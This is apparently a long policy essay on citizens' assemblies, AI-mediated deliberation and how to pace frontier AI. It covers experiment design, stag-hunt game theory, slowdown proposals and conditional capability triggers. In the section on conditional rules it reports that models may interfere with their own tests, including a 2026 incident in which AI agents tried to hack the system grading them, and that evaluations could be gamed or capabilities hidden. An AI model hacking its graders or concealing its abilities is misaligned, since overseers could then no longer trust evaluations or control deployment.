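An experiment could settle much of this by varying discussion time, waiting time and the use of AI separately. Researchers would randomly assign groups to one of four schedules, with the same question, briefing and experts:

| Schedule | Hours of discussion | Weeks from first to last session | Who collates and summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 | Staff |
| B | 12 | 4 | AI |
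| C | 12 | 1 | AI |
| D | 3 | 1 | AI |

Each schedule differs from the one above it in one way. Comparing A with B would show whether anything is lost when software takes over the clerical work. Comparing B with C would test the value of the gaps between sessions, and comparing C with D would test the value of discussion. If AI's supporters are right, A, B and C should do about equally well. If Enríquez and colleagues are right, D should do worse, and people in it should change their minds less often for good reasons.

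For any measure of quality *Q*, researchers could express the loss between two neighbouring schedules as

loss = (average *Q* in the longer version − average *Q* in the shorter version) / standard deviation

Good choices for *Q* would be how much participants know about the issue, how well they can explain the other side's case and whether their new views last. Endorsement of a final statement would be a poor choice, because a tired group may endorse anything. The researchers should also tell each group the final decision, then ask the people who had opposed it whether they accept it.

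The experiment would have to be large. The number of groups needed for each schedule, for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With *d* at 0.3, about the size of the chatbot's benefit in the reflection experiment, *n* is 175. Testing four schedules, each with 175 groups of ten, would therefore take 7,000 people, almost as many as the 2022 poll on virtual worlds. A smaller trial might find no significant difference between 12 hours and three because it had too few people to detect one, and a government in a hurry could wrongly conclude that three hours was enough. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable.

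Researchers should also run the experiment on at least two kinds of question. Three hours may be plenty for a question like how to label AI-generated adverts, where nearly everyone agrees at the start. People deciding who should get the next kidney may still be learning what the others stand to lose after ten hours.

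## Choices about frontier AI

Reforming kidney allocation took 20 years, but the problem patients faced changed little in that time. People deliberating about frontier AI can't assume their problem will stay the same, because the technology may change a great deal between their first briefing and the official response.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, rose even faster. Leading models scored under 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, and by November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

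Taiwan acted quickly on online fakes, but the 157 days between its experts' meeting and the new law would have taken up about two thirds of that eight-month rise. The hypothetical 40-week deliberation would have lasted longer than the whole rise.

AI test scores show how fast a briefing can go out of date. Citizens who met in October 2025 to discuss the future of freelance work would have learned that AI could handle about one project in 40, but thirteen months later it could handle two in five. The scores don't measure effects on society, however, and employers may take years to adopt a capable system.

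### Deliberations about AI so far

Colorado's governor signed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. According to the trade publication Government Technology, legislators later delayed enforcement from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In October 2025, while the law's future was in dispute, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the law's proposals. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build and use predictive systems.

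These samples limit what Colorado could learn about its residents. If opinion on a proposal is about evenly split, the margin of error on the difference between deliberators and the control group is roughly 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after the deliberation would narrow both margins, but the Colorado sample could still be too small to detect a shift big enough to matter in an election.

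At about the same time, the governor asked business, education and consumer-rights advocates to settle the dispute. Five months later, they agreed on a plan to replace the law, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. In its summary, the Stanford lab doesn't credit the poll with any part in that agreement or mention any role for AI in the discussions. The advocates had an advantage over the poll's participants because they could bargain over a text and then stop opposing it.

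Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents how the county government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends and worked for a total of more than 1,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. The rejected proposals are weak evidence that the group was not just trying to be agreeable. New America describes AI as the subject of the assembly, not as a tool for running it. County officials were due to discuss the recommendations publicly in November 2026, but the assembly's influence will depend on whether the county changes how its staff use AI.

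AI played a larger role in a November 2025 forum on AI agents. Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, reports that 503 people in the United States and India used the AI-assisted Stanford platform to discuss how companies should develop and deploy these agents. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Companies can act on such advice sooner than a legislature can, but they are not obliged to follow it.

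International work is still mostly preparation. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into global AI governance, launched a white paper in July 2026. It then published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance and organised workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The UN has moved slowly, taking about two years to create places where countries could begin to talk. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that the UN convened an advisory body on AI in 2023, adopted a set of commitments in 2024, and established the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel in August 2025.

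All these efforts dealt mainly with how people should use or regulate AI systems. No organizer asked participants to decide how fast companies should build more capable ones.

### Many decisions in quick succession

Choices about frontier AI may get harder than the recent test scores suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, during which societies would face one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

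Their argument starts from the fact that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times as fast as people's. AI starts from a low base, so at first this hardly affects the total. Suppose AI does 1 percent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year. After one year it does a quarter as much as people, and after two years more than six times as much. From then on, almost all growth in research comes from AI, and technology advances much faster.

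The decisions that follow could include how to control new weapons, how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power, and what rights digital beings should have. To illustrate the difficulty, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

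Nothing would be lost if everything sped up equally, including human thought, but people and institutions don't speed up with technology. For them, a tenfold acceleration would be like being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. A 40-week deliberation would span almost eight years of technological change at the old rate. Using AI to speed up discussion and writing cut the total to 32.8 weeks in the earlier example, which would still span more than six years of change.

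One objection is that more research effort doesn't produce proportionally more progress. A thousand brilliant chemists who share one laboratory will spend most of their time waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. More recent evidence supports the early steps of their argument. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace. This evidence is about AI research, however, and a century's worth of progress in medicine or energy would also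 need factories, trials and equipment.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advice from more capable AI to help governments, but they think some choices will come too soon to wait for it. Other choices get harder with time. For example, countries may agree to share power over advanced AI while nobody knows who will lead, but a country that already leads would have much less reason to sign. A public with time for only a few deliberations should therefore start with the questions it can't reopen later.

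### AI-assisted negotiation

The research organisation Forethought suggests using AI to help people coordinate before they face choices about frontier AI. Its *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools that developers could build with near-term AI.

The easiest tool to build is "fast facilitation". An AI system privately interviews 3 to 300 people, maps their disagreements, looks up relevant facts and proposes a statement or next step. People approve the proposal or complain, and the system revises it as many times as the decision warrants. Forethought cites DeepMind's Habermas Machine as evidence that the idea works. Fast facilitation extends that system by adding background research.

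"Automated negotiation" gives each party its own AI delegate. The delegates deal with a neutral mediator, which can learn each side's secrets without passing them on. Suppose two AI companies are discussing delaying their next models. Company A would wait up to six months if B waits at least four. Company B would wait up to five months if A waits just as long. Neither wants to reveal its limit, because the other would then demand that it wait that long. A mediator that knows both limits can propose five months each.

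The same example shows the main weakness, which is that parties can lie about their limits. Suppose A hopes for a better deal and falsely tells the mediator that its limit is three months. B will only match that, and A demands four, so the mediator will find no agreement, although one exists. Forethought acknowledges that, according to mathematical impossibility results, a party will sometimes gain by lying unless the system forgoes many good deals. It also says that high-stakes negotiations need security that isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve a person's deeper interests. It suggests practising on small matters, such as office temperature.

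Better coordination can also harm people. AI companies could use confidential negotiation to collude against the public, and a small group could use it to plan a coup. Forethought expects carefully chosen tools to do more good than harm, partly because it thinks competition will otherwise push developers to race.

Of Forethought's six tools, confidential monitoring would do the most to stop a race. A trusted AI system would check that each side is keeping an agreement, without revealing what it sees. Forethought lists the tools roughly from most to least achievable and puts this one last.

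### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, has argued for several years that randomly selected citizens should help govern AI. Landemore, Sorota and Tang made that case in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (June 2023). In September 2026, Landemore and Tang, a former Taiwanese minister, applied the argument to the speed of AI development.

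On 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk also expressed support. Landemore and Tang (2026) wrote *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* in response. They argue that such statements can't stop the race, because companies compete with each other and the United States competes with China. American companies and officials resist binding rules mainly by saying that China would win if they slowed down. Ending the international race would remove that argument.

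Landemore and Tang think each race is easier to end than it looks, because the competitors would all prefer a shared slowdown if they could trust each other. The competitors therefore need assurance, not a world government. Assurance requires a way to verify what each competitor is doing and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators when the companies engage them and set the limits they judge against. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

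### The stag hunt

Their argument depends on what kind of game the competitors are playing. In a parable by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the others then go hungry. The stag represents a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare represents the lead one competitor gains by racing.

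The table gives invented values to the outcomes for two countries. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States and the second is the value to China:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both slow down, neither gains by switching to racing, since 3 is less than 4. If both race, neither gains by slowing down alone, since 0 is less than 2. Either situation can therefore last, and the outcome depends on trust. Let *p* be the chance, in American eyes, that China will slow down. Slowing down is the better choice for the United States if

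4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 2/3

A company with more competitors needs much more trust in each of them. If it has four rivals, each independently 90 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is only 66 percent. That is just below the two thirds the company needs if a single defector spoils the result.

If racing alone is worth more than a shared slowdown, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With 5s in place of the 3s in the table, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and trust can't solve the problem. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". A leader who believes this is playing the prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If winning is worth 5 and disaster is worth 0, racing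 alone is worth less than the 4 from a shared slowdown once the chance of disaster exceeds 20 percent. Whether the stag hunt is the right model therefore depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks the race is.

Verification can help a great deal in a stag hunt. If inspectors detect racing early, a country that slowed down can start again before it falls far behind, so its worst outcome might be worth 1.5 instead of 0. It would then need only a one in three chance that its rival would cooperate:

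4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/3

An assembly can't provide this kind of protection itself. Its members can't inspect data centres, so they would have to depend on the evaluators' reports, and their findings could be no more reliable than those reports. Governments would also be reluctant to show them secret evidence.

It could do more about who the inspectors are and what they measure. An assembly could appoint the evaluators and set the limits, which would address Landemore and Tang's complaint that the companies now do both. It could also help rival countries agree on a speed limit. Many limits would be better for both countries than a race, but each would suspect any limit the other proposed and might find it easier to accept one that came from neither side.

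It is less certain that governments would see the assembly as neutral. If seats followed population, an assembly of 100 would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government might object to those numbers and doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. Giving both countries the same number of seats would make the assembly less representative of humanity but perhaps more credible to the two governments that matter most.

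An assembly could also make it politically damaging for a leader to break an agreement. But voters can punish an American president more easily than a Chinese one, so this pressure would do little to reassure Americans about China. Public opinion has had limited effect even in the United States. Hendrix cites five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, while the Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown. An assembly would be more useful if it worked out what people would give up for a slower pace and what exceptions they would allow, since merely confirming the preference for a slowdown would add little.

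The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on random selection and deliberation, and recommends studying the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour. That criticism is relevant here because an assembly disbands after it reports. Parties, unions and campaigns would then have to keep up the pressure on governments for as long as the agreement lasted.

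### Deliberating faster

A government can try to keep up with AI by speeding up its deliberations, slowing down the technology, or deciding in advance what to do when a particular capability appears.

The most ambitious plan for speed comes from Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. She would prefer a global process in person but doubts that there is time. She proposes three tiers instead:

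1. Companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Language models turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months, with regional differences left visible.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly then ratifies, changes or replaces the text.

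The first tier's planned reach is realistic. According to Landemore, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Anthropic has already used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in one week. The plan is also sensible given the uncertainty about how much time remains. If AI develops quickly, the public will at least have a draft, and if it develops slowly, later tiers can correct the first tier's mistakes.

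But people in the first tier would talk only to a machine, so they would be answering a survey, however detailed, rather than deliberating. Chatbot users are also unrepresentative of humanity. Landemore replies that many constitutions now considered legitimate began by excluding women, and that later generations corrected them. This is only partly reassuring, since those corrections took generations and the plan exists because time may be short. If companies come to use the first draft to guide how they train their models, people in later tiers might find the draft hard to change.

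The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which courts can't enforce but gained influence over decades. She hopes to add incentives, such as keeping countries out of joint safety research if they refuse to take part. Without such incentives, the text could still take decades to gain influence, even if it takes only months to write.

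The proposal's history also suggests that slow discussion was not the main obstacle. More than three years passed between the 2023 call for a global deliberation and Landemore's plan for a faster one. That was enough time for several assemblies, but no institution with the necessary money and authority convened one on the scale she wanted.

A further objection to making speed the aim is that deliberation may be, as DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests, an intentional way to slow things down just enough for decisions to be legitimate and safe.

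### Slowing the technology

Amodei's plan for slowing down has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its systems and training methods, which Anthropic has committed to do. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments help with this step because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

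He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants to use the time mainly for safety research, but adds that it would also allow more public deliberation. A public process would gain much more time from this delay than from AI mediation, which saved 7.2 weeks of a 40-week deliberation in the earlier example. One to two years is 7 to 14 times as long as that saving, and would leave room for at least one complete, unhurried deliberation.

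In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turns the idea into principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without meaningful human control. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

Delay also harms people who would benefit from the technology. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every year of delay would mean more deaths, although slowing the most dangerous capabilities need not delay every medical use. Supporters of delay also have to explain how they would use the time. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers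 could learn little from the models of that period about the dangers of later ones.

The practical obstacle is reaching agreement. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to work out the details. As the stag hunt suggests, this isn't enough, because each of them can sincerely prefer a shared slowdown and still race if he doubts that the others will slow down.

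A slowdown doesn't guarantee deliberation either. If governments use the extra year only for private talks with companies, the public will be no better informed. So a law that limited the pace could also set a date for a citizens' assembly and require an official answer before the limit expired.

### Deciding in advance

Conditional decisions avoid the need for faster deliberation by moving it earlier. Suppose a dangerous capability will appear in week 60. A government that starts a 40-week deliberation then will have an answer in week 100. If it starts the same 40-week deliberation now, it can adopt a conditional rule in week 40, and the rule can take effect when the capability appears in week 60.

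Such a rule has to specify a capability, who will test for it, what happens if a model has it, and what happens if the testers are late. For example, a law might require a company to stop using a model to build its successor if independent evaluators find that the model can do most of that work. The restriction would last until evaluators confirm that certain safeguards are in place, even if they miss their deadline.

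Kornbluh describes proposals like these in the United States. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards each level requires. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already work under a similar system of biosafety levels. Kornbluh also wants default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, as Congress once required for hazardous waste. Such defaults would help with the official response, the stage at which public deliberations often stall, because rules would take effect even if the agency did not act.

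Citizens are well suited to part of this work. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends assemblies for deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and for reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. It advises against having them diagnose a technical incident, which calls for speed, expertise and sometimes secrecy. For emergencies, it suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do. Members would not need to understand how a model failed to decide, for example, whether officials may shut it down when hospitals depend on it.

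People who decide in advance may misjudge a situation they have not yet seen. MacAskill and Moorhouse include "unknown unknowns" among the challenges of an intelligence explosion, and no one can write a trigger for a danger nobody has thought of. A rule might also cover a risk that turns out to be harmless. Regular reviews would help with both problems, and AI mediation could help with the reviews, since a group that already knows the subject may need only a short session to update a threshold.

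Measurement is harder to fix. In results Anthropic published in November 2026, the leading earlier models scored about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. If a government had planned a mild measure at 25 percent and a strict one at 40, that single release would have triggered both. To give any warning, triggers have to be set well below the level that causes concern, or apply to models that companies are still training.

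Companies would also have an incentive to test late or to avoid showing a model's full ability. The models may interfere with tests too. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents tried to hack into the system grading them. A trigger based on one public benchmark would be easy to defeat in these ways, so evaluators would need private tests and access to models before release.

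Legislators may abandon even a good rule before it is triggered. Colorado's law had no capability threshold, but legislators passed it well in advance and then postponed it before it could take effect. The Sum & Substance calls the original rules "widely derided", so reconsidering them may have been wise. But legislators can use the same power to abandon a good rule when companies object. Requiring a new citizens' assembly, or at least a public explanation, before any postponement would make it harder to abandon a rule quietly.

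The case for conditional rules is strongest when people can describe a danger in advance and evaluators can test for it. Slowing down is more useful against dangers nobody can yet describe, because it gives people time to notice them. Faster deliberation supports both approaches but cannot replace them.

### When developers build the mediator

A company whose products are under discussion may also supply the software that reports what the public thinks of them. Google DeepMind's researchers worked on the Habermas Machine and on the charity and reflection experiments, so Google has produced much of the best evidence on AI mediation while also competing to build frontier AI. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but the researchers never asked participants in those experiments whether to restrict Google.

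In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the same concern about the slowdown itself. He allows that Amodei's worries may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Rules that limit everyone's pace can protect the company in front. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which makes companies more likely to agree to it but also gives outsiders reason for suspicion.

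Like the city that wanted driverless taxis, a company can steer a consultation through its choice of questions. Landemore suggests asking people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. A company could leave out the last question, or ask how to make its next model safer without asking whether to build it.

Companies also decide what happens after they consult the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. This made the model less biased in some areas than the standard version. But according to Landemore, a small internal team, advised by the model and a few outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input.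 One team combined bridging scores, GPT-4 tools and expert advice to write policies for AI (*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, 2023). Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

Landemore's proposals are in tension. In August she asked the companies to run the first tier of a global consultation on their platforms. In September she and Tang argued that evaluators engaged by the companies could not reassure a rival government. Such a government would have the same reason to distrust a summary of world opinion produced by an American company's chatbot. Landemore recognises the danger, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She proposes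 having several companies' models work together and letting people correct the results in the later tiers, with the UN in charge of the final assembly.

Using several models protects less against bias on this subject than on others. Claude and Gemini come from competing companies, so comparing their outputs might expose bias about which company to trust. But both companies could gain from lighter regulation, so agreement between their models would be poor evidence that a statement about regulation was neutral.

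An auditor could test for both kinds of bias by swapping details in the inputs. To check whether a mediator favours its maker, the auditor would give Claude and Gemini the same opinions about restricting an AI company, naming Anthropic in one version and Google in the other. If each model wrote a milder statement about its own maker, that would reveal the conflict of interest. To check for a bias towards the whole industry, the auditor could replace AI with another risky technology, such as gene editing, in arguments that apply equally to both.

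A public body can avoid part of the problem by using its own servers to run a model that anyone can download, and by publishing the instructions it gives the model. The developer may still have left a bias in the model, but would not see the submissions, write the question or control the summary. The public body may not need the newest model either, since the Habermas Machine used a language model from 2022 and did better than amateur mediators. Companies could pay into a fund that an independent panel controls, and answer citizens' questions as witnesses alongside their critics.
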